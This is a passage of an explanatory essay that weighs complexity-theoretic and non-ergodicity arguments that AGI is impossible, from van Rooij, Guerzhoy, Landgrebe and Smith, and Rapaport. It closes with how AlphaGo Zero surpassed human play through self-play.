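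What van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia theorem is the statement that even this is intractable. The proof works by showing that anyone who could do it quickly could also quickly solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit k. You are promised that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program within the size limit predicts the label every time, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. The cases could hardly be further apart, but telling them apart is NP-hard, as Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved. The link between the two problems is as follows:

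1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run her method many times and test each resulting program on fresh examples.
4. If a perfect program exists, her method will sometimes find one that beats chance, and the tests will reveal it. If no program within the limit can beat chance, none of hers will.
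5. The best test score therefore settles the question, and quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and her co-authors say that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that today's impressive systems are "decoys" that careful testing will expose. They extend this claim to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, which they regard as just as open-ended as the whole mind. They also argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because if making and joining the pieces were both tractable, building the whole mind would be too. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported more simply that AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible" and that there will never be enough computing power to create it by machine learning.

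The paper also makes a milder claim, that companies shouldn't call AGI inevitable. That is fair, since nobody has proved that training will produce it. But van Rooij and colleagues say such a claim requires a proof that the search will succeed in a realistic time, and almost no engineering project could meet that standard. Nobody had such a proof for the jet engine, and AGI could be quite likely even if it is far from inevitable.

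### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies a gap in the second step of the argument. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof applies it to an arbitrary set of strings and labels, which might have nothing to do with human behaviour. A method could fail on such data and still learn human behaviour well.

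The paper uses the same symbol, a curly D, for both human behaviour and any source of examples that a computer could simulate efficiently. If D means human behaviour, the proof fails because nobody has shown how to turn the hard problem into a question about human behaviour. The proof works if D means any such source, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can do. Guerzhoy traces that general point to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, and few people who expect AGI would dispute it.

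Guerzhoy illustrates this by applying the proof to other tasks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test programs that recognise objects. If you replace "human behaviour" in the proof with "the right labels for ImageNet photographs", every step still works, and the conclusion is that no program can tractably learn to label them. But neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. Guerzhoy also gives a clearer example, which is learning whether an image is on average brighter or darker than mid-grey. The same proof would also imply that learning this is intractable, although a beginner could write a program to do it in minutes.

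The no-free-lunch theorems matter little in practice because real problems, including human behaviour, are regular. People mostly write grammatical sentences and make legal chess moves, and the scenes they see consist of objects with edges and surfaces. A learning method can use this regularity by starting with a tendency towards some kinds of solution, which researchers call an inductive bias. The networks that did well on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. Children learn to behave like the people around them from far less data than Dr. Ingenia has, so they evidently start with biases that fit the task. This shows that human behaviour is easier to learn than the worst cases in the proof, at least for a learner with the right biases, though it doesn't show that engineers will find biases as good as children's.

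According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a post by van Rooij on X answer this by stressing that the sources of examples in the proof are not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to simulate them in a reasonable time. This rules out some outlandish cases but leaves in a great many that are nothing like human behaviour. For example, a computer can encrypt messages with a cipher very quickly, but an observer without the key can't predict the output.

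A more promising repair would be to find cipher-like behaviour in humans. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that people with pen and paper can follow any procedure that a computer can, so a person could encrypt a message by hand. If the examples included many such people, no learner could predict what they would write. Guerzhoy has two replies. If the data include the person's intermediate working, the task may become much easier. If the data leave out the secret key, the task becomes impossible, but a human onlooker couldn't predict the result either, so failing would not show a lack of intelligence. We would expect a humanlike machine to be able to encrypt the message when given the key, which computers do well.

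### Where the difficulty comes from

Hirahara's proof shows that the hard cases are even less like ordinary learning than Guerzhoy's objection suggests. When a perfect program exists for one of these cases, the labels follow a simple linear rule. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s at certain fixed positions, and 0 if the number is even. The learner doesn't know which positions matter.

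Rules like this are easy to learn. With strings of four bits, suppose that 1000 has the label 1, 0100 has 0, 0010 has 1 and 0001 has 0. Then only the first and third positions matter, so 1110 must have the label 0. Real examples are messier, but each one gives an equation, and the method taught at school for solving simultaneous equations will find a rule that fits them all. As Hirahara says, finding a rule that agrees with the data is easy, but deciding whether that rule can be written as an especially short program is NP-hard.

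The difficulty in these cases comes from the limit K, not from the data. A rule of this kind takes about n bits to write down, because it only has to mark which of the n positions matter. If Dr. Ingenia's program may be slightly longer than the description of one situation, she can learn the rule quickly. For situations of 1,000 bits, the program needs room for about 125 more characters of text. In the cases on which Van Rooij and colleagues' proof relies, more memory therefore makes the problem easy, although they say that an engineer who buys more memory faces the same problem with a larger K. Real AI models have billions of weights and don't have to be the shortest programs that could do the job.

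There are other reasons to think some things are unlearnable, however large the program. If secure ciphers exist, no fast method can learn to predict their output, as Valiant noted in 1984. So there is probably no fast way to learn everything. For AGI, the relevant question is whether the things people do resemble ciphers, and the theorem doesn't address that.

A learner also doesn't have to reproduce a complicated process exactly to be useful. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, argues that machine learning copes with complex systems by using probabilities. A forecaster who can't compute the path of every raindrop can still give a 30 percent chance of rain and be right about how often it rains on such days. Fortnow shows that in the extreme case, where the data come from a generator designed to look random, the best any such model can do is treat them as random,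 which gives it no advantage over guessing. Human text and behaviour clearly don't look random, because models predict them far better than chance.

This creates a serious problem for the Ingenia theorem as a description of real AI. For a large language model, the passage so far is the situation and the next word is the behaviour. If the model has 100,000 words to choose from and a few hundred would be reasonable, a random choice would be reasonable well under 1 percent of the time. Current models could not produce a readable paragraph if they did only slightly better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems do not meet the theorem's low standard, and they cite studies in which the systems make errors no person would make. Those errors show only that the systems are imperfect, while the theorem requires them only to do slightly better than chance.

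They also say that any such system will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but these could still be a tiny fraction of all situations. There are 2^1000 possible situations of 1,000 bits, so a system that went wrong in only one in a million of them would still be wrong in about 2^980, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

They can reply that intractability concerns what happens as situations become more and more complex, so success on short passages proves little. This is correct, and it means no experiment could refute the theorem. But it also makes the theorem much less useful for prediction. The theorem doesn't specify how complex a situation must be before learning breaks down, whether a page of text or a library, and the situations people actually face are limited in size.

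### Hard in the worst case

Many NP-hard problems cause engineers little trouble. The best-known is satisfiability, or SAT. Given a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", you have to decide whether any combination of values meets all of them. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

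Yet chip designers look for faults using programs called SAT solvers, which routinely handle problems with millions of variables. The solvers avoid trying every combination by setting one variable, working out which others are then forced, and recording the cause of any contradiction so they don't repeat it. This works because a chip has a regular structure, with parts that mostly affect their neighbours. People can construct far smaller problems that defeat the same solvers.

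Sometimes it's possible to say exactly what makes a problem easy. Guerzhoy gives the example of 2-SAT, in which each condition mentions only two variables. "A is true or B is true" means that if A is false, B has to be true, and if B is false, A has to be true. A computer can follow these chains of consequences from one variable to the next. There is no solution exactly when some variable being true would force it to be false, and being false would force it to be true. Checking this takes hardly any time, even though SAT in general is NP-hard. So the fact that SAT is hard doesn't show that a particular kind of SAT problem is.

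Likewise, a proof that learning is hard from some sources of examples leaves open whether it is hard from examples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy adds that he has not shown it to be easy. Perhaps nobody will ever find a suitable inductive bias, but establishing that would take evidence about both people and learning methods.

Behaving like a person is also different from being as capable as one. The paper uses the phrase "human(-like or -level)" to cover both, but its formal task is only about likeness. A chess program can beat every human and still be a poor imitation of a grandmaster. An engineer would judge a machine that designs bridges by whether the bridges stand up. So even if imitating people turned out to be intractable, a machine might still match or surpass them in another way, such as by trying things out and learning from the results.

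### The assumption behind the proof

The Ingenia theorem depends on the unproved assumption that NP contains some problem that no fast randomised method can solve, even with a small chance of error. Computer scientists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that such methods can solve. Hirahara's result means that a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would yield a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which is a contradiction only if the assumption is true. The assumption implies the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast non-random method. The great majority of specialists believe both.

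Both were still open in late 2026. A proof that one-way functions exist would settle them. Modern cryptography relies on these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In October, *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) still described their existence as unproved. If someone refuted the assumption that they exist, the Ingenia theorem would fail. A proof would complete the theorem mathematically, but the theorem would still cover arbitrary sources of examples, and Guerzhoy's objection would be just as strong.

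Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. The same year, he added an argument from evolution in a workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026). He points out that the Earth is a physical system and that it produced creatures who use language. If P ≠ NP would make producing such creatures intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely has happened here. Guerzhoy thinks doubting that P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in such a coincidence.

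This is ingenious, but his own earlier point suggests a third possibility. Evolution had to produce one kind of mind in one kind of world, and that task may be tractable even if the general problem isn't, in which case we needn't doubt that P ≠ NP. The argument also gives engineers little reassurance about the resources they would need. Evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, and may have produced a mind by a route that no company has the resources to follow. It also didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, because there were no humans to supply them.

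The workshop paper sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke. Penrose claims that no computer can do what the mind does, while van Rooij and colleagues claim that a computer could do it but could not learn to. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many other well-known objections to language models are also doubts about what the models can learn, even when phrased as claims about what machines can never do. He thinks that even the objections precise enough to formalise are far from proved, often because cognitive science is not advanced enough.

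To prove that human behaviour is unlearnable, someone would first have to describe it mathematically, in enough detail to distinguish it from ImageNet, which machines can learn, and from ciphers, which they apparently can't. Nobody has done this. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can, because human beings are too complex for any adequate mathematical model. If they are right, the kind of theorem van Rooij and colleagues were looking for is impossible, and the case against AGI has to rest on the complexity itself.

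## Are human minds too complex to model on a computer?

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, argue that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. They are not hostile to AI. Landgrebe founded a German company that sells it to insurers and other businesses, and the book ends with a chapter on the good it can do. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument and added a chapter on the status of physics. Taken together with their paper of October 2026, the argument runs like this:

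1. A complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, produces human intelligence.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages from the past can mislead about what happens next.
3. Mathematics cannot adequately model such systems.
4. Computers can run only mathematical models.
5. So no computer can reproduce what the human brain does.
6. The only way to build an AGI is to reproduce in software what the human brain does.
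7. So AGI is impossible.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but critics mostly deny that mathematics is as limited as Landgrebe and Smith believe, or that an AGI would have to copy the brain.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems, such as the weather, an economy or a living body, from merely complicated ones, such as a nuclear reactor, whose behavior engineers can predict with equations. Energy keeps flowing through complex systems, their parts change and acquire new functions, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. Landgrebe and Smith list several such properties, but they call the lack of ergodicity the formal core of their case.

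### A gamble that ruins almost everyone

If one person rolls a fair die a thousand times, the average will be close to 3.5. If a thousand people roll a die once each, the average will also be close to 3.5. A process is ergodic when these two kinds of average agree in the long run. In symbols,

(1/T) Σ X(t) → E[X] as T grows

where X(t) is the value at time t in one particular history, the sum covers the first T steps, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories.

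As an example of a non-ergodic process, imagine a bag with equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Each person draws a coin and keeps tossing it. Across the whole group, half the tosses come up heads, but each person gets either all heads or all tails.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory. A player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if a fair coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 percent a round. After two rounds, a player who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. In a long game, heads and tails come up about equally often, and each pair of them multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player's wealth therefore shrinks by about 5 percent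 a round, while a few extremely lucky players keep the average up.

The players who go broke are staking everything they have on every toss. Someone who stakes only a fraction F multiplies their wealth by 1 + 0.5F after a win and by 1 − 0.4F after a loss, so one of each gives

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

This is largest when F is a quarter. John Kelly worked out the general rule for such bets in 1956.

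| Share of wealth staked | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round | Typical result from $100 after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | −5.1% | $0.52 |
| Half | 2.5% | 0% | $100 |
| A quarter | 1.25% | 0.6% | $186 |

The player who stakes a quarter of their wealth on each toss gets richer even though they can't predict any of the tosses. So it is sometimes possible to act well in a non-ergodic process without being able to predict it.

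Machines can learn to do this, although the usual training method doesn't teach it. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) let a standard reinforcement-learning program choose its stakes in this game. After the program had practiced for 100,000 games, they ran it 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, starting each run with 100 units of wealth. The median run ended with 0.00025 units. They then changed the reward to the growth in the logarithm of wealth, which turns repeated multiplication into addition and so makes the two kinds of average match. With this reward, the median run ended with 5,645 units.

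The same trap exists outside casinos. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one for every step it takes. A ten-step route goes through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes twenty steps. The short route earns about 89 points a trip on average, and the safe one earns 80. But a robot that always took the short route would earn about 8,900 points, on average, before someone destroyed it, while a robot on the safe route would pass that total on its 112th trip and keep earning. The paper also describes three ways to train programs to do well over the long run of a single history, though researchers have tried them only on fairly simple tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft.

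All this assumes that the odds stay the same. If the chance of winning the coin game fell to 40 percent, a player who kept staking a quarter of their money would lose about 1.6 percent of it a round, and would do best to stake nothing. Someone who kept a record of recent tosses would eventually notice the change. But if the odds changed too fast for any record to reveal, nobody could bet on that coin with confidence. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, and they think machines are defeated when the odds are unknown and shifting.

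### When the world stops resembling the data

Training makes a network's average error small on a set of examples, but its users want a small error on later cases. Statisticians can show that the first tends to lead to the second if the old and new cases come from the same source and there are enough examples for the kind of model in use. If the source changes, the guarantee no longer holds. A program trained to forecast demand for air travel on figures up to 2019 could have had an excellent record and still been useless in April 2020. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human behaviour and its surroundings always change in this way, so that no sample of the past is ever adequate.

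They treat this as a consequence of non-ergodicity, but the two are different problems. In the coin gamble, the players' wealth is non-ergodic, yet the odds never change and a learner can estimate them to any precision. With the bag of trick coins, someone who had seen only a two-headed coin would be badly wrong about a stranger's two-tailed one, but a single toss would correct them. More generally, Hanneke (2022), in *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses*, proved that if the process generating a learner's inputs is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, then a learner that keeps updating can do as well in the long run as the best fixed rule. Hanneke called the further requirement of ergodicity "superfluous".

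The serious difficulty is therefore change, but in theory learning can sometimes succeed even then. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) identifies which processes allow a learner to succeed in the long run, without assuming that the data are stationary. For learners that keep adapting as new cases arrive, a single method succeeds on every process where any method could. These results put no limit on how long learning takes, so they are little help to an engineer who needs an answer this year, but they count against the idea that learning in a changing world cannot be treated mathematically.

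A system can also work without a guarantee that it will. No theorem guarantees that someone who learned to drive in Ohio will be able to drive in Naples, but most people manage it because the two places have a lot in common. How well a system copes with change depends on how much stays the same, and testing is the way to find out. Landgrebe and Smith, who distrust the benchmarks on which AI models score well, predict that tests with constantly renewed problems will show that machines can't handle anything absent from their training material. Mathematics alone cannot settle this prediction, because it is about the results of experiments.

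Large language models have undermined an earlier version of the argument. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) reasoned that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no program can reproduce that behavior, and AGI is therefore impossible. Large language models now hold conversations on almost any subject, and engineers built them without a mathematical theory of dialogue, which still doesn't exist.

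Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, don't regard this as a refutation. They allow that machines can partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. But a partial model may be good enough for many purposes, as weather forecasts are. They therefore need some reason to think that machines will always fall short of what people do, and not just of a complete model of how people do it.

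### If brains are physical, why not simulate one?

Many people find the argument unconvincing because the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects. It seems, then, that a computer could in principle simulate a brain and reproduce its intelligence.

The second step relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in the 1930s that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea from procedures to nature. His principle holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary Turing machines can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system after a time t is

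e^(−iHt/ħ) × (its state at the start)

where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy, including all the interactions between its parts, ħ is a constant of nature and i is the square root of −1. Anyone who knew H and the starting state of a brain, and had a good enough computer, could in principle work out the rest.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. One is that the principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved. They are right, and people who cite it as established fact overstate their case. But an unproved principle may still be true. To use this answer to argue that computers cannot model human minds, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the principle fails for brains.

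They also say that nobody could ever obtain the information the simulation would need: H and the exact state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy. This is a good reason to think that nobody will copy a particular brain particle by particle, but not that nobody will build something as intelligent. People are all intelligent even though no two brains match at this level of detail and nobody's brain matches what it was a second ago, so intelligence cannot depend on having each particle in exactly the right state.

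Their remaining answer is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system and not predict an open environment. But real brains can't predict an open environment either; they react to it. A perfect simulation would react to new input as the original brain would, so it could cope with any surprise the original could.

Landgrebe and Smith's second answer contains an important concession. They say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once someone knows the equations and the starting conditions, only that nobody can obtain these. The book made a stronger claim. It distinguished what is impossible with today's technology, what the laws of physics forbid, and what cannot be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and it said that AGI is impossible mainly in the mathematical sense. The 2026 paper instead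 refers to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. This is a claim about what people can find out, and it leaves AGI both conceivable and physically possible.

Copying brains is hard. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) pointed out that nobody could yet model the worm's behaviour. By then, though, language models built without copying any brain were already writing essays and computer code.

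### What a big enough network can represent

The builders had trained neural networks, and the 1989 theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function seems to promise that such networks can do anything. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of this universal approximation theorem for networks with a single layer of units between input and output, which compute

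g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

The network multiplies the inputs x by the weights in A and adds the constants in b. It passes each result through a fixed curve σ, then uses C to combine the results into an output.

When there is one input and σ is S-shaped, this is enough because the units can be combined to approximate any continuous curve. Each unit produces a smooth step, and subtracting one step from another that starts slightly earlier leaves a bump. A row of bumps with the right heights follows the curve like the bars of a bar chart, and narrower bumps follow it more closely.

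Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials, sums of terms such as 3x² and 5x, can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, so this property alone doesn't show that a system could pass a medical exam. The theorem for neural networks also puts no useful limit on how large the network must be. With ten bumps along each direction, a function of two inputs takes 100 bumps, but a function of a hundred inputs takes 10^100. Some functions have regularities that allow a much smaller network, but the theorem doesn't identify those functions.

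Landgrebe and Smith object that training may never find the right weights. They also point out two restrictions on the theorem. It covers only a bounded region, so a network that fits a curve perfectly between 0 and 10 may give any output at 20. It also assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate. Human behaviour may not be one, since a person asked the same question twice may give different answers.

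A network can avoid the second restriction if its input includes everything said so far and its output is a probability for each possible answer. Large language models work like this, up to a limit on the length of the input. But almost no long input ever occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from other conversations, and the theorem does not show that it can. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that the theorem does nothing to show that AGI is achievable. They also accept that, as the theorem does show, a network's capacity to represent things is not the obstacle.

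### Rapaport's objection

The most direct reply came from William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, the University at Buffalo. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim, but that their evidence supports only the first.

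A proof that something is truly impossible assumes that it exists and derives a contradiction. Turing used this method to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will run forever. Landgrebe and Smith instead examine the known types of mathematical model in detail and find that none is good enough to represent the human mind. They don't show that the existence of AGI would lead to a contradiction.

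They anticipated the suggestion that someone might invent a new type of mathematics. That would take discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, they say, and physicists as great as Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman concluded that such an advance would never come. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport replies that an appeal to authority is not a proof, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. Unlike AGI, a perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics. The survey in the book is reasonable evidence that nobody will write down the equations of the brain in the next few years, but weak evidence about the next few centuries.

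In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) found one short argument in the book that tries to rule out every future method. According to this argument, a running computer program is always a process in a predictable, rule-following system, so it can never adequately model a complex one. Simon answers that this confuses a model with the thing it represents, since a map of the Alps can be flat. Simon also gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules. The patterns can become so intricate that the only way to find out what will happen is to run the program.

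Rapaport's other main objection is that an AGI would not need a perfect model of the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the way a system does something, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. In this sense, a pocket calculator simulates a person doing long division, though it doesn't work as a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport points out that human drivers don't have it, so it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do.

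He somewhat overstates what Landgrebe and Smith demand. As Simon notes, their definition of an adequate model allows for errors that don't matter for the purpose at hand. But this makes their position harder to defend, because whether a model is adequate then depends on the task. A model that can't predict what a particular accountant will say might still be adequate for doing the accounts. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that most of the tasks people do can't be adequately modelled, and turbulence in the brain's blood vessels has no obvious bearing on that.

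Some complex systems allow good approximations for some purposes, and there seems to be no way of knowing which without trying. Simon gives the example of motion under gravity. There is no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies, and their paths can be chaotic, but NASA still hit an asteroid 160 metres across, seven million miles away, with a spacecraft travelling at 14,000 miles an hour. Simon adds that nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead.

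Rapaport also borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. The pilot of a hot-air balloon doesn't need to know how each molecule of air moves, and would only be distracted by that much detail. A large balloon holds hundreds of times more molecules than the particles Landgrebe and Smith count in a brain, yet the pilot can fly it using a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that this works because the motions of the molecules average out, and that a brain's particles don't average out in the same way. Nobody yet knows whether intelligence has a similarly simple description, but their argument requires that it has none, and they haven't shown this.

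Rapaport compares them to someone who thinks that the only way to the moon is by ladder and proves that no ladder is long enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows of another method that is certain to produce AGI. But it does point to the weakest premise in their argument, which is that an AGI would have to emulate the brain.

### How brains manage without a model

Landgrebe and Smith can argue from the environment without that premise. Any machine that acted in the world would have to deal with weather, markets and other people, which are complex systems it could not model. But people can't model these systems either. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. If so, intelligence does not require an adequate mathematical model of the world.

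Simon turns this into a dilemma about what it means to cope with a complex world. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the world would, then people don't cope. They can't tell whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and sun cream. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping only means muddling through with rules of thumb that work most of the time, then people do cope, but there is no reason why a computer couldn't follow such rules too.

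To save their argument, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something in how brains cope that a machine could never have. As materialists, they can't appeal to anything beyond physics. They do say that much practical skill is unconscious and never enters training data. But evolution produced brains without any equations for them, and training produces networks whose workings nobody wrote down. A trained network is a mathematical object, as premise 4 requires, but nobody needed a theory of the brain to make it.

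Some very simple devices deal with disturbances they cannot predict. The governor on one of James Watt's steam engines had two metal balls on a spinning shaft. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed down, they dropped and opened the valve again. This held the speed roughly steady as the load on the engine varied. Simon mentions the governor because some philosophers think the mind is more like a governor than a computer, and points out that by Landgrebe and Smith's own standards the governor is an ordinary, predictable machine.

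This kind of feedback works when mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. A robot can't learn from its first mistake if that mistake destroys it. People have the same weakness and partly make up for it by learning from what happened to others.

Brains still differ from most current AI models. A brain keeps changing throughout life, while a language model's weights usually stay the same after release. The model can take in new information, such as that day's news, as part of its input, but this is not the same as learning a new skill. Researchers have long worked on machines that keep learning in a changing world. Baumann and colleagues point out that this is necessary even in an unchanging world if it is too complex for the learner to model, because it will then appear to change. This applies to people as well as machines, so both have to keep correcting themselves.

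Landgrebe and Smith's objection about samples applies most strongly to a machine that learns only from a fixed record, such as a collection of old conversations. No such record can cover everything people may say next. The objection is weaker against a machine that can act, observe the results and adjust, because such a machine collects current data from the world.

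## How can a machine teach itself to outdo its teachers?

A machine that learns from human examples can outdo its teachers if it also learns from the results of its own actions, because it can then discover where they were wrong. A machine that only imitates people can generally do no better than match them. For example, a network that only learns to predict a chess player's next move will reproduce the player's mistakes along with the good moves.

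By the usual measures of information theory, running a fixed procedure on some data can't add information to them, which appears to support the intuition that a machine can't outdo its teachers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fits poorly with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with little more than the rules of chess and reached a superhuman level. The rules and the training procedure are short, so by those measures the finished program contains almost no information beyond them.

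The usual measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The prime factors of 8,633 are fixed, but most people would need a few minutes to find that they are 89 and 97. In the same way, the rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but a player can't use that move until somebody works it out. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They note that a high score doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task, but they show that computation alone can raise the score. So people put an enormous amount of calculation into AlphaZero as well as the rules.

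### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned first by predicting the moves of human experts and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 a version of it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

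AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. It takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its weights start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

Before each move, the program looks ahead by simulating 1,600 lines of play, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a simulation, it picks the move a with the highest value of

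Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

with these symbols:

- Q(a) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that the search has reached through this move.
- P(a) is the probability that the network gave the move before the search began.
- N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N is the total for all moves.
- c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores.

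The formula favours moves that have led to good positions and moves that the network rated highly but the search has hardly tried. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80 percent and move B 20 percent, but the positions after A are worth 0.1 and those after B 0.3. With c set to 1, about 1,450 of the 1,600 simulations will go to B. The search can reverse the network's preference in this way because it evaluates positions several moves further on, some of which are finished games that the rules can score exactly.

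Training then turns the result of the search into a lesson for the network:

1. The program plays a game against itself and records, for each position, the share of simulations that went to each move. These shares are written π.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The result z is 1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².
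4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over and generates the next 25,000 games.

The part of the loss with z and v is small when the network predicts the winner correctly. The part with π and p is small when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. In the example above, that part is 1.47 when the network prefers A by 80 to 20, and it falls to 0.33 when the network prefers B by 90 to 10. The last part discourages very large weights.

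After training, the network comes closer to choosing, without a search, the moves that used to take 1,600 simulations to find. The program's own search serves as the network's teacher, and when it starts from this better network it finds better moves still, which the network then trains on.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games, roughly 19 a second. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, on 29 million games, and tested it against its predecessors. On their rating scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75 percent chance of winning.

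| Program | Used human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Even without looking ahead, its network was almost as strong as the program that had beaten the European champion.

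To test how much human examples helped, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict experts' moves, and it was right 60.4 percent of the time. The self-taught network predicted experts' moves less accurately, but within a day of training it was beating the network that had learned from them. Critics of van Rooij's argument would expect this difference between imitating experts and matching their skill. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and eventually preferred variations that nobody had known.

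The programmers did give it the exact rules, a scoring method, a network suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing. The rules were the most valuable, because they provided both a perfect simulator and a perfect verifier. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and neither has hidden information.

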